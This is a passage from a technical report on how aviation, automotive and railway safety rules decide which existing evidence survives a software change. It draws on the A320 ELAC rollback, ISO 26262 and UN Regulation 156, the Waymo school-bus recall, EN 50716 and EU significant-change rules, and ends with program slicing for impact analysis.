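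These computers, called elevator aileron computers (ELACs), help control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Each A320 has two. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, JetBlue told the FAA that flight data pointed to the second one, which the airline replaced. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* reports that the aircraft had the newest ELAC software.

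That version, L104, was a safety improvement. After certain failures, an A320 switches to a control mode called alternate law, which has fewer automatic protections against dangerous manoeuvres. According to Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), L104 added a limit on how far the nose can rise in this mode, to delay a stall if a pilot pulls up inappropriately. It also kept some protections available after double failures elsewhere in the system.

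On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) to replace L104 with the earlier version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made this compulsory from the end of the following day. The only exception was that an aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The FAA issued its own emergency directive on the same day as EASA. In December, Airbus (2025) said that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the modification.

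Among aircraft with L104, the alert covered all those with the newer engine option, but older models only if they had upturned wingtips called sharklets or an activated function that reduces the load on the wings. The same software could therefore require urgent action on some aircraft but not others, and the alert gives no reason for the difference.

### What is known about the cause

EASA stated that Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified a malfunction of the L104 unit as a "possible contributing factor". The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) used the same wording. Neither directive mentions radiation. The NTSB report, also relying on Airbus's assessment, lists "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. The three agencies' agreement therefore adds little independent support.

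In a press statement of 28 November, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In its alert to airlines, the company said that one type of ELAC hardware, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running L104, but that all earlier software for the same hardware was unaffected.

Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026) how software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. A high-energy particle can change a single 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Aircraft designers usually deal with this by having several channels perform the same calculation and compare results, so that one corrupted result does not prevail. Software can add a second layer of protection. On the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and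 colleagues stored three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit reversed.

For example, the number 12 is 00001100 in eight bits. With every bit reversed, it is 11110011. If a particle flips the third bit of the first copy, that copy becomes 00101100, or 44. The program can reverse the third copy back to 12, detect that it matches the second, and repair the first. A new function that stored the number only once would use 44. It would pass every ordinary test but be less resistant to radiation than the older functions around it.

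Daniels suspects that something like this happened with L104, and that the new functions were not cross-checked by another channel and lacked enough software protection, such as triple copies. Daniels presents this as a guess, because Airbus had released no further details. It fits Airbus's statement that earlier versions were unaffected, but so do other explanations, such as an error in how the new software handled a switch between the two computers.

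The NTSB published its preliminary report on 29 January 2026. In late August 2026, the copy on NTSB Reports still described the investigation as ongoing and gave no final cause. Investigators have not criticized the impact analysis for L104, and the public documents do not describe it.

If Airbus is right about radiation, however, the case matters for the third premise, that each piece of evidence concerns an identified part. Resistance to radiation would then depend on the hardware and software together. A developer who changed only the software could not simply keep the old evidence of resistance, and would have to check whether the new software was as well protected as the old.

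### Returning to an approved baseline

Airlines could act within days because L103+ was already an approved baseline. Before the aircraft could fly again, Airbus needed good reason to believe that the earlier version didn't have the fault and was still suitable for the aircraft. It did not have to find the exact fault, write a correction and verify it first.

The work was also quick on many aircraft. Since 2009, Airbus has offered A320 flight-control computers that can be loaded with new software without being removed from the aircraft. In its alert, Airbus estimated three hours of labour. A mechanic identifies the software on both ELACs, then loads L103+ onto one, checks the part number it reports, and does the same for the other. The FAA estimated the labour cost at $255 per aircraft for the roughly 550 US aircraft that might need the work.

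Other aircraft could not load the software on board and needed different computers. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, cited unnamed sources who said about 1,000 older jets needed a hardware change. An airline that could not obtain the replacement computers could not run the approved version on those aircraft.

An older software version may also be unsafe on a newer aircraft. Airbus' article on loadable software, *A320 Family Aircraft configuration*, describes what can happen when mechanics install the wrong version. An aircraft with sharklets needs software that limits the load on its wings. An ELAC version from before sharklets lacks that function, so the wings may experience loads and fatigue that nobody has studied. If one aircraft has both kinds of software, its computers can send conflicting orders to the elevator actuators. The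 same hardware can hold either version, so mechanics can't tell them apart from outside and have to check the software's part number in the cockpit.

Rolling back too far can also reintroduce a hazard that a regulator has already ordered airlines to remove. According to a rule on the US Department of Transportation website, the FAA had required airlines to replace ELAC version L80 with L81 on some aircraft and to install L83 or L91 on others, but later decided that these aircraft needed even newer versions. A rollback must therefore use a version that satisfies every directive still in force, and the most recent approved version without the fault is usually the safest choice.

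Even a suitable rollback removes whatever the update had improved. Aircraft that returned to L103+ lost the additional protections of L104, and their pilots needed to know this. Airbus warned in its article that crews may otherwise rely on a safety function that their aircraft no longer has. After the November alert, it promised to amend the flight documentation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July, gave airlines seven days from its effective date to amend the flight manuals of affected aircraft.

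The July directive replaced the emergency one and kept the ban on L104 for those aircraft. It also allows airlines to install later ELACs if Airbus's instructions make them eligible and they are not among the affected units. L103+ therefore does not have to be permanent, and Airbus can restore the lost protections in a new version. That version will need its own evidence, which must cover resistance to radiation if the company's explanation is correct.

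## Car software under ISO 26262 and the UN rules on updates

Car makers also change software in vehicles that are already on the road, often over a mobile network. ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. UN Regulation No. 156 is binding in the countries that apply it and covers whether an updated car still matches its legal approval, so an update can satisfy either document without satisfying the other.

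ISO 26262 adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The second edition (ISO, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, but not how well a correctly working system performs. ISO has marked this edition for revision, but its catalogue still lists it as the published one.

### Impact analysis for items and elements

In ISO 26262, an item is a system that provides a vehicle function, such as automatic parking. Its parts, down to single software units, are called elements.

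Each project starts with an impact analysis of the item. Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a training course that follows the standard clause by clause, sets out the steps. Engineers first decide whether the item is new, a modified version of an existing item, or an existing item that will be used in a new environment. They then describe the changes to the design, the implementation and the environment, assess how these changes affect safety, and list the safety activities to perform.

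The category for new surroundings covers cases like the first Ariane 5, which reused old code on a new flight path. A car maker that moves a parking system from a small car to a heavy van has to analyse the move even though the system itself is unchanged. The lifecycle overview in the 2011 edition had only two categories, new developments and modifications.

A second analysis applies when a project reuses an existing element. Engineers identify what has changed in the element's surroundings and judge whether the element can meet the safety requirements of its new item. They also check whether earlier assumptions still hold and whether the existing safety documents are adequate for the integration. Suppliers often develop an element before they know which car will use it, so they base its requirements on assumptions about that car. The standard calls such an element a safety element out of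 context, and the company that installs it has to validate the assumptions. This resembles the guarantees and dependencies of Fenn and colleagues, except that the supplier has to guess some of the dependencies.

Car makers sometimes want to reuse software that predates ISO 26262 or comes from another industry. ISO/PAS 8926 (ISO, 2024) provides a separate framework for such software, including criteria for deciding when the software needs external mechanisms to detect and control its failures.

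Under ISO 26262, a company can reuse old evidence through tailoring, which means omitting a safety activity or performing it differently. The company must record the tailoring in the safety plan with a rationale. To claim compliance, it must meet every requirement unless it has shown that the requirement does not apply or that not meeting it is acceptable. The company must therefore repeat each activity by default, unless it can justify omitting or changing it.

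Under the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, a company that altered a system already in production when the edition came out had to apply the standard only to the modifications. In 2018 ISO replaced that rule with a requirement to tailor the lifecycle to the alteration. The tailored lifecycle can include work on parts that the change affects but nobody edited.

At every ASIL, someone must also review the item-level analysis and judge whether the item is in the right category. The reviewer may work for the same company but must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. ISO 26262 does not provide for third-party certification, so no equivalent of the FAA engineer has to agree with the result.

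### When a change reaches a safety goal

The further up the chain of safety requirements a change reaches, the more work it reopens. The hazard analysis is at the top. For each hazardous event, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are in a situation where it could happen, and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm. These ratings determine the event's ASIL. Engineers then set a safety goal, such as "the car shall not steer without a command". The goal inherits the event's ASIL, as does, normally, every requirement derived from the goal.

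Suppose a parking function steers the car at up to 10 km/h, and an engineer raises the limit to 50 km/h so that the function also works in slow traffic. Engineers rate a hazard's severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and difficulty of control from 1 to 3. The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three ratings. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Unwanted steering while parking might rate 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 7 and ASIL A. In traffic, a crash could kill someone, drivers spend more of their time there, and they have less time to react, so the ratings rise to 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 10 and ASIL D.

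The engineer has edited one number, but much of the old evidence is now too weak, including evidence for code that behaves exactly as before. According to Omnex, the standard highly recommends an informal walkthrough of the system design at ASIL A. At ASIL D, it highly recommends a formal inspection and makes no recommendation for or against a walkthrough. Simulation and vehicle tests are recommended at ASIL A and highly recommended at ASIL D. ASIL A does not require an overall assessment of functional safety, while ASIL D requires one by someone from another department or organisation. Aircraft developers face the same problem when they need a higher software level than they originally worked to.

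A change can also undermine an assumption about how people drive the car without affecting a safety goal. For example, the controllability rating might assume that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. If an update removes the reminder to do so, engineers have to revisit the rating and the validation behind it, even if the steering software is the same. Omnex notes that drivers' behaviour may also change as they become familiar with a new safety system. In that case the old evidence becomes outdated without any software update, and only monitoring of cars in use would reveal it.

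By contrast, if a change does not affect the hazards, ratings or assumptions, engineers need to revisit only the requirements and tests below the level where the change is made. Correcting a rounding error in the parking function's distance calculation might require new unit tests, integration tests and a few test manoeuvres in a car, but no change to the hazard analysis.

### From change request to record

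ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* divides change management into much the same steps as the IEC 61508 procedure: planning, change requests, analysis of each request, evaluation, and implementing and documenting the change. For the parking function, the analysis would list the hazard analysis among the documents to revise. In the evaluation, people with the authority to accept or refuse the change decide whether it goes ahead, and they may well refuse a convenience feature that raises an item from ASIL A to D. If they accept it, the team makes the change, repeats the affected work and records what it changed.

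The result is a new baseline. According to Omnex, at release the company must document one baseline for the hardware and another for the embedded software, including its calibration data. These data are the adjustable numbers that tune the software to a particular car, so changing one changes the baseline.

The safety case, the structured argument that the item is safe, has to change too. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a method that aims to reuse as much of the old safety case as possible while keeping the reuse sound. The method starts from a model of the system, a record of the change and trace links to the safety case. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm of this kind, called GSN-IA. It first traces how the change spreads through the system model, then follows the links into the safety case and marks each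 claim or piece of evidence to be revised, rechecked or reused. It searches the safety case twice, once for direct dependencies only and once until no further dependencies remain.

### Elements of different ASIL on one computer

One computer in a car may run both steering control at ASIL D and a diagnostic log with no safety role. If a fault in the log could disturb the steering, the log would have to be developed as rigorously as the steering. Engineers can avoid this by showing freedom from interference, which is the car industry's term for what partitioning aims to achieve. ISO 26262 defines it as the absence of cascading failures between elements that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement.

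ISO 26262 groups interference between software elements into three categories: memory, timing and execution, and exchange of information. Engineers protect memory and timing much as they do in aircraft, and check messages for loss, delay and corruption. The *Best Practice Guideline* (2020) from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, covers two designs for computers whose functions have different ASILs. In one, each part is developed to its own ASIL, and in the other, everything is developed to the highest ASIL.

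The choice affects how much work every later change takes. Suppose the steering has 300 tests and the log has 40. In a mixed design with effective protection, a change to the log requires its 40 tests and a check that it still fits its memory and time limits. Without the protection, a fault in the new log could reach the steering, so the engineers would have no good reason to skip the 300 steering tests. Every edit to the log, however trivial, would also require ASIL D methods.

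This protection doesn't block effects that travel through intended connections. If the steering reads a temperature from the log and reduces its force when the motor is hot, a wrong temperature can arrive in a valid message, on time and in the right place, so impact analysis still has to follow that link. A common cause can also disable two elements together even when neither can cause the other to fail, as happened to the two identical units on Ariane 5. ISO (2018) therefore includes an analysis of dependent failures in Part 9, alongside the criteria for letting elements of different ASIL coexist.

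### The proven-in-use argument

A company can also justify omitting some safety work by citing the road record of an item or element. Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires the company to identify this candidate and analyse its field data and any modifications to it.

At ASIL D, the company must show with 70 percent confidence that potentially dangerous incidents occur no more than once per 10<sup>9</sup> hours of operation. If incidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. For 70 percent confidence, this chance must be no more than 30 percent at the limiting rate, so λT must be at least about 1.2 and the company needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> hours without an incident. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would accumulate that in three years. Rushby's hundred airliners would accumulate only about 10<sup>7</sup> hours in their service life, so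 this argument is far more practical for mass-produced cars than for aircraft.

Software changes quickly weaken the field record. Suppose the company updates the software after three years and the new version runs for one year, or 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours, without an incident. This supports a rate of at most about 3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, three times the limit. To add the earlier hours, the company has to show that the modification could not have affected the behaviour in question. The field record then depends on the impact analysis, so it cannot serve as an independent check on that analysis.

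The count also leaves out any incident the company doesn't hear about. A driver who corrects a brief tug on the steering wheel may never report it. Even with perfect reporting, the hours are relevant only if the new use resembles the old one.

### UN Regulation 156

In Europe and many other countries, a car maker needs type approval before it can sell a model. An authority or its testing organisation examines a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer must build every other vehicle to match it. Software updates complicate this because they can change cars years after the examination. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the car maker Stellantis, said UN Regulation 156 aims to ensure that the software on a vehicle "is and stays compliant" with its type approval.

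UN Regulation No. 156 took effect on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), and an EU regulation published on EUR-Lex made it part of European type approval. According to the software company itemis, the rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. They cover updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

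*UN Regulation No. 156*, which Glama hosts online in English, requires a manufacturer to first obtain a certificate for its software update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer complies. If the certificate merely expires, existing type approvals remain valid.

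The manufacturer must have a process for determining which other systems depend on the updated one, which vehicles should receive the update, and whether it is compatible with their last known hardware and software. For each update, the manufacturer records the purpose, the systems that may be affected, any effect on approved systems, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification. It must also ensure that if an over-the-air update fails to install, the car can return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protection is narrower than the A320 rollback because it doesn't cover a fault that appears weeks after installation.

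An identifier called an RXSWIN connects the software to the approval. The X stands for a UN regulation number, so the RX79SWIN identifies the software relevant to approval under Regulation 79, on steering. For each identifier, the manufacturer keeps a register of software versions, with data for detecting unauthorised changes. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic port and look up which versions the car should contain. In the original version of the regulation, a manufacturer could declare the software versions instead of storing an RXSWIN in the vehicle.

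### Deciding whether an update affects type approval

The manufacturer assesses whether an update could alter a parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority used to approve it. It also checks whether the update adds, changes or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval. As part of this assessment, it considers whether entries in the approval documents need to change and whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". This last criterion is an unusually direct condition for keeping old evidence. The manufacturer separately checks for effects on any other system that the car needs for safe operation, whether or not that system has type approval.

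For a car with lane keeping, the process might give these results:

| Update | Effect on the steering approval | What the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the navigation screen | None | Records the assessment and releases the update |
| Clearer fault message from the steering unit | Approved software changes, but the parameters and test results still hold | Records the assessment; the RXSWIN can stay the same |
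| Higher top speed for lane keeping | Old test results no longer cover the car | Seeks an extension or new approval; the RXSWIN changes |

The second row depends most on the manufacturer's judgment. Under the FAA's 2003 procedure for minor changes, the agency or its authorised engineer had to agree with each classification before the equipment went into service. Under Regulation 156, the authority certifies the process and can inspect the records, but the manufacturer can release an update without further approval if it concludes the type approval is unaffected. This is faster, and probably necessary for companies that send out many updates, but an update released because of an honest mistake in the assessment may reach the whole fleet before anyone outside the company reviews it.

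Regulators are still revising the RXSWIN rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024) lists an April 2024 proposal to make the RXSWIN mandatory and let countries phase out new registrations without it by 2028. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) reports that new RXSWIN provisions went to the UN's vehicle regulation forum in August 2025 as a first series of amendments. Under a later document on interpreting these provisions, summarised in *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates registered vehicles would need an RXSWIN for each type approval it assesses, unless it plans no updates for that system.

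Another difficulty is that one approval may have to describe both new cars and older ones with different hardware. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would let manufacturers apply for separate approvals for the two groups, avoiding duplicate tests where possible. Germany has reported a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's management system and another granted the type approval. GlobalAutoRegs records Germany's proposal that the same authority should do both, and the United Kingdom's objection that this would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. When two authorities are involved, the one that relies on the manufacturer's assessments has not examined the process that produced them.

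### Self-certification and the Waymo recall

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. A manufacturer can generally send out an update without asking the agency first. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and remedy the defect free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is an over-the-air update.

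Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, went through this process in 2025. In September, a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. US states require traffic to stop for such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo changed how its driving software responds to stopped school buses and finished updating the fleet on 17 November. In December, after the update, it filed the recall, which covered about 3,000 vehicles.

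Waymo stated that the update had made its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. An outsider cannot tell from this claim alone which situations the company tested, how it measured human drivers, or which older test results it kept. The update may have reduced the number of illegal passes, but the Austin district reported more of them afterwards, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

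An impact analysis under ISO 26262 might not have helped much. If the sensors and computers worked as designed and the driving software still passed the bus, nothing malfunctioned in the standard's sense. The car industry treats such shortcomings separately, as the safety of the intended functionality. Engineers then have to judge whether the new software behaves well enough across the many ways a bus can stop on a street, which they cannot determine from trace links to the edited code. This is harder when the driving software relies on neural networks, which ISO covers in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

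## Railway software under EN 50716 and the European rules on significant change

In the European Union, a change to a train's software can require three separate decisions. Under the software standard EN 50716, the supplier decides whether the change is major or minor. Under EU regulations, the railway company decides whether it is significant for safety, and the company managing the vehicle's design decides whether the train needs a new authorisation.

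EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), is a standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards. It covers software for signalling and for equipment on board trains, and replaces two older standards, EN 50128 and EN 50657. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards, and the Slovak edition of EN 50716 cancels the Slovak versions of both older standards from that day.

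Suppliers can keep their old evidence under EN 50716 because CENELEC allows them to treat software developed under any version of EN 50128 or EN 50657 as compliant and reuse it in new projects. Aircraft developers, by contrast, must bring their processes up to DO-178C before they declare an older program equivalent. EN 50716 applies in full to an existing system only after a major modification. For a minor one, only clause 9.2, on maintenance, applies.

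### Who analyses a change and what they repeat

Clause 6.6 requires a change management process, which a configuration manager oversees. An impact analysis must state which verification, validation and assessment to repeat, and the change needs authorisation before the team makes it. The clause does not assign the analysis to a particular role.

After every change, the team returns to an appropriate phase of development, as under IEC 61508, and then carries out all the later phases. If the team makes several changes, it has to analyze their combined effect, and CENELEC notes that together they might require a complete retest.

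In a guidance annex, CENELEC lists three scopes for repeating verification: only the changed components, all the components the analysis identifies as affected, or the complete system. For a change to the speed estimator B in the earlier train controller, these scopes would require 4, 16 or 20 tests respectively. The choice depends on the number of components affected, how critical they are and the kind of change, but CENELEC gives no thresholds. The narrowest scope keeps 12 old results for the brakes, doors and log, so it is defensible only if the new estimator still meets the guarantees that those components rely on.

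The supplier also classifies the modification as major or minor, and must submit this decision with a justification to the validator, who authorises the software's release. From SIL 1 upwards, an assessor also evaluates the decision. The assessor may work for the supplier but must be organisationally independent of the project. Since CENELEC doesn't define "major" or "minor", the classification can depend heavily on the assessor's willingness to disagree with the supplier.

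CENELEC's rules for software tools allow a supplier that adopts a new compiler version to rely on evidence for the earlier version if the supplier shows that the differences do not affect the other tools and that the new version is unlikely to contain significant unknown faults. The second condition is about likelihood, whereas the usual argument for an unaffected part is that it behaves exactly as before.

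A supplier installing a new release must have a procedure for returning to the previous one. CENELEC recognises that security updates are often urgent, but still expects thorough testing and approval before any update to safety-related software.

### How the duty grows with the integrity level

EN 50716 has five levels: SIL 1 to 4 and, below them, Basic Integrity. It grades each technique by level, but SIL 1 and SIL 2 share the same grades, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4.

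| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Data recording and analysis during maintenance | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Traceability | Recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

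A supplier that omits a highly recommended technique must generally record why it used an alternative. At every level, clause 9.2 requires a safety impact analysis for each reported problem or enhancement, even where the table gives impact analysis a lower grade. The record of each change must also cover its effects on hardware, software, human interaction and the environment. A supplier at Basic Integrity may have more choice of method for the analysis, and it has no assessor to check the result.

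Traceability supports the premise that dependencies are recorded. If engineers cannot adequately trace an item in the requirements, design or code, they must demonstrate that it does not affect the system's safety or integrity.

### Non-interference and application data

Non-interference is the railway counterpart of freedom from interference in cars. As in cars, a supplier without evidence of it must treat all the components as having the highest integrity level among them. The evidence should cover shared hardware, timing, data and messages, and show that the system can reach a safe state in time after it detects interference.

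This clause applies only to components with different safety integrity levels. If the brake logic and door logic are both SIL 4 and share a processor, the clause does not require evidence that they don't interfere with each other, because both already meet the strictest requirements. But a new version of the door logic could still take processor time from the brake logic, so a supplier that wants to rely on the old brake test results needs that evidence anyway.

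CENELEC also requires a strict separation between generic software and application data. Many railway suppliers write one program and use data to adapt it to each site or train, much as aircraft developers use parameter data items. An interlocking, for example, prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes, and its data describe the tracks, points and signals of one station. Engineers must be able to update either the program or the data without updating the other, unless the interface between them changes.

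Suppose 200 stations use the same interlocking program. If one station gets a new siding, engineers prepare and verify one new set of data, and the evidence for the other 199 stations remains valid. If the supplier corrects the program, it must show that the new version works with a station's existing data, or revise that data, before installing the new version there. One correction can lead to 200 compatibility checks. The supplier could reduce this work by showing that the new program handles every set of data that the interface permits.

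The separation preserves the evidence about the program, but a correct program can still cause an accident if its data contain a wrong value. CENELEC therefore makes functional testing of application data mandatory at every level, including Basic Integrity. At SIL 3 and 4, it also highly recommends a formal proof that the data are correct.

### Deciding whether a change is significant

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), as amended in 2015, covers technical, operational and organisational changes to a railway. The company responsible for the change, called the proposer, may be a train operator, an infrastructure manager, a maintenance company or a manufacturer. If the country has no rule of its own for identifying significant changes, the proposer first considers whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer uses expert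 judgement and six criteria to decide whether it is significant:

- the worst credible outcome if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it;
- how new the change is to the railway sector and to the company;
- how complex it is;
- whether the company can monitor the changed system throughout its life and intervene;
- whether the company can go back to the earlier system;
- what the change adds to other recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant.

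The last criterion makes it harder to split one large change into several small ones. The European Commission does not weight the criteria, so two competent companies could judge the same change differently.

If the change is not significant, the proposer only has to document why. If it is significant, the proposer must carry out a full risk assessment, and an independent body must examine both the process and the results. A company that wrongly judges a change not significant therefore avoids the independent assessment that might have exposed the mistake. National safety authorities supervise how companies apply the regulation, and railway companies summarise their decisions on significance in annual safety reports, but both checks may come after the change is in service.

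In the risk assessment, the proposer can justify accepting a risk by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Comparison with a similar system most resembles incremental recertification. The old version of a train can serve as the reference if it has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval, and has similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions. The proposer can then limit the search for hazards to the differences between the two versions, but must show that the new one is at least as safe.

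An assessment body also may not reopen another body's accepted report on the same system if the proposer shows that the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same and that the earlier assessment used equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. The inertial unit from Ariane 4 would not have met these requirements on Ariane 5, because the flight path was different.

### Changes to an authorised vehicle

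A train also needs an authorisation, which normally refers to an approved vehicle type. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/545* (2018), a European register lists each type's basic design characteristics, the parameters that identify it. A change that alters these characteristics without requiring a new authorisation creates a new version of the type, while a change to an existing type that does require one creates a new variant. The EU's railway interoperability directive sets the criteria for requiring a new authorisation. The company responsible must document even changes that leave the basic characteristics unaltered, so that the technical files stay accurate. An applicant for authorisation must use the risk assessment process of Regulation 402/2013 to identify the safety requirements.

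Railway companies find this process slow. *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026), a position paper from their European association, CER, cites a survey on trainsets upgraded with ERTMS, the European train control system. Authorisation took one to four years, during which the trainsets could not run in daily service. Companies also have to apply separately for each vehicle type, even if the change is identical. For a radio modification in France, engineers sorted 132 vehicle types into 12 groups and needed only 12 conformity assessments, but there were still 132 applications.

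Examining each type makes sense because the same equipment can behave differently in different surroundings. The French grouping keeps this safeguard if the types in each group are alike in every respect that matters to the change, which is a question for impact analysis. CER also suggests letting qualified companies certify their own changes up to a certain scope, with periodic audits, as in aviation. That would save its members time and money, but its safety would depend on how often companies misjudge what a change affects.

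### A new braking curve

Suppose a train's on-board computer enforces a braking curve, which sets the highest permitted speed at each distance from a red signal. If the train goes faster, the computer applies the brakes. The curve is calculated for a train that can slow down by 0.7 metres per second every second. After fitting better brake pads, the operator raises this figure to 0.8 so that trains can run closer together.

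If we ignore the delay before the brakes act, a train with speed v and deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. At 160 km/h, this is 1,411 metres with the old deceleration figure and 1,235 metres with the new one, so the computer intervenes 176 metres later. If wet rails limit the actual deceleration to 0.7 m/s², the train passes the signal at about 57 km/h.

If the deceleration is a value in the application data and the supplier has already verified the program for values from 0.5 to 1.0, the program stays the same. Engineers verify the new value and repeat the functional tests that depend on it, and the supplier could reasonably call this a minor modification. If the operator instead wants the computer to choose a curve based on the weather, the software requirements change. The team then returns to the requirements phase, traces the effects on the brake commands and the driver's display,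 and checks the new program against each train's existing data.

For the railway as a whole, even the change to a single value looks significant because the worst credible outcome is a collision. This is so even though the change is simple and the operator can monitor how well the trains brake and reload the old value. If the operator had also recently reduced the allowance for the brakes' delay from 4 seconds to 3, and judged that change not significant, the computer would intervene another 44 metres later at 160 km/h, or 221 metres later in total.

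The operator could use the train with the old curve as its reference system. The doors and lights have not changed, so they need no new risk analysis. The shorter braking distance does need one, and the operator would need evidence such as braking tests on wet rails. If the change alters a braking parameter listed in the register, the company managing the change must also decide whether the result is a new version or a new variant that needs authorisation.

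An edit that is minor for the software can therefore be significant for the railway. Software tests can show that the computer calculates the new curve correctly, but they can't show that 0.8 is a safe assumption on wet rails.

### The railway position on machine learning

Although the table above lists machine learning as "Not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4, a supplier may still use it if it records the rationale in its software quality assurance plan. The assessor may then accept or reject the justification. Conventional techniques are an easier route because CENELEC lists approved combinations, which the assessor must accept as valid if the supplier applies them correctly. None of the approved combinations for software architecture includes machine learning.

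In the annex on machine learning, CENELEC explains that conventional developers break system requirements down into software requirements, then into an architecture and components, and verify each step. A trained network learns its behaviour from examples instead, so this chain of traceable steps is missing. CENELEC identifies four problems that it was not confident existing or emerging techniques could solve:

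- The training data must be complete enough that a situation missing from them is unlikely to occur in service.
- Engineers cannot analyse the structure of the trained software, so they do not know how much of it their tests cover and cannot fill the gaps with static analysis.
- A network generalises to cases that nobody specified, which makes it hard to check that it has learned the correct function.
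- A small alteration to an image can completely change how the network classifies it, partly because the network relies on statistical correlations rather than causes.

The second point is too strong for small networks, because researchers can prove some of these networks' properties mathematically. The annex also dates from 2023, when CENELEC found no generally recognised good practice for verifying machine learning.

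CENELEC does not discuss retraining, but its reasons are relevant to it. Without links from requirements to parts of the network, engineers have no basis for separating affected weights from unaffected ones, and could reverify nothing smaller than the whole network. The fourth problem also weakens any argument that old test results still hold because the network's new inputs are only slightly different.

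A supplier might instead keep the network out of the safety argument. For SIL 1 to 4, EN 50716 recommends a safety bag, an independent computer that monitors the main one and prevents unsafe actions, even if it can't determine whether the main computer's output is correct. For example, a network could suggest a speed while a conventional monitor enforces the braking curve. If the safety argument relied only on the monitor, retraining the network would not invalidate the evidence for the monitor. This would not work for a network that detects people on the track, unless the monitor had another way of detecting them.

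Treating the weights as application data raises the same problem as treating them as parameter data in aircraft. Engineers can check a station's data against its actual tracks and signals, but they have nothing comparable to check an individual weight against. CENELEC also describes the untrained model as a program with undetermined parameters and calls the result of training "trained software". On that reading, new weights mean new software, so the supplier can't use the separation between program and data to keep the network's old evidence.

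## How reliably engineers and tools find what a change affects

The aviation, car and railway rules all rely on impact analysis to decide which old evidence a developer can keep. However, no analysis can always find exactly what a change affects, and studies suggest that engineers and their tools both miss much of it in practice.

### Why tools report too much

Suppose an engineer edits a line that runs only after a loop has finished. The edit matters if and only if the loop ends. A tool that could always tell whether an edit matters could therefore always tell whether a loop ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Real computers have finite memory, so a tool could in principle check every possible state, but there are usually too many to check.

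Designers can make a tool over-approximate, which means it reports everything a change might affect and errs only by including things the change doesn't affect. The extra reports add testing time, but a missed effect could leave invalid evidence in the safety file.

Program slicing is a common way to do this. A forward slice contains every statement that a chosen statement could influence, either by supplying a value or by deciding whether the other statement runs. A backward slice contains every statement that could influence the chosen one. For example, a train's door program might have six lines:

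1. Read the wheel sensor.
2. Calculate the speed from the reading.
3. Add one to the count of readings.
4. Check whether the speed is above 5 km/h.
5. If it is, lock the doors.
6. Write the count to the log.

The forward slice from line 2 contains lines 2, 4 and 5. A new speed calculation can't alter the count, so engineers can keep the results of tests that check only the log. The backward slice from line 6 contains lines 3 and 6.

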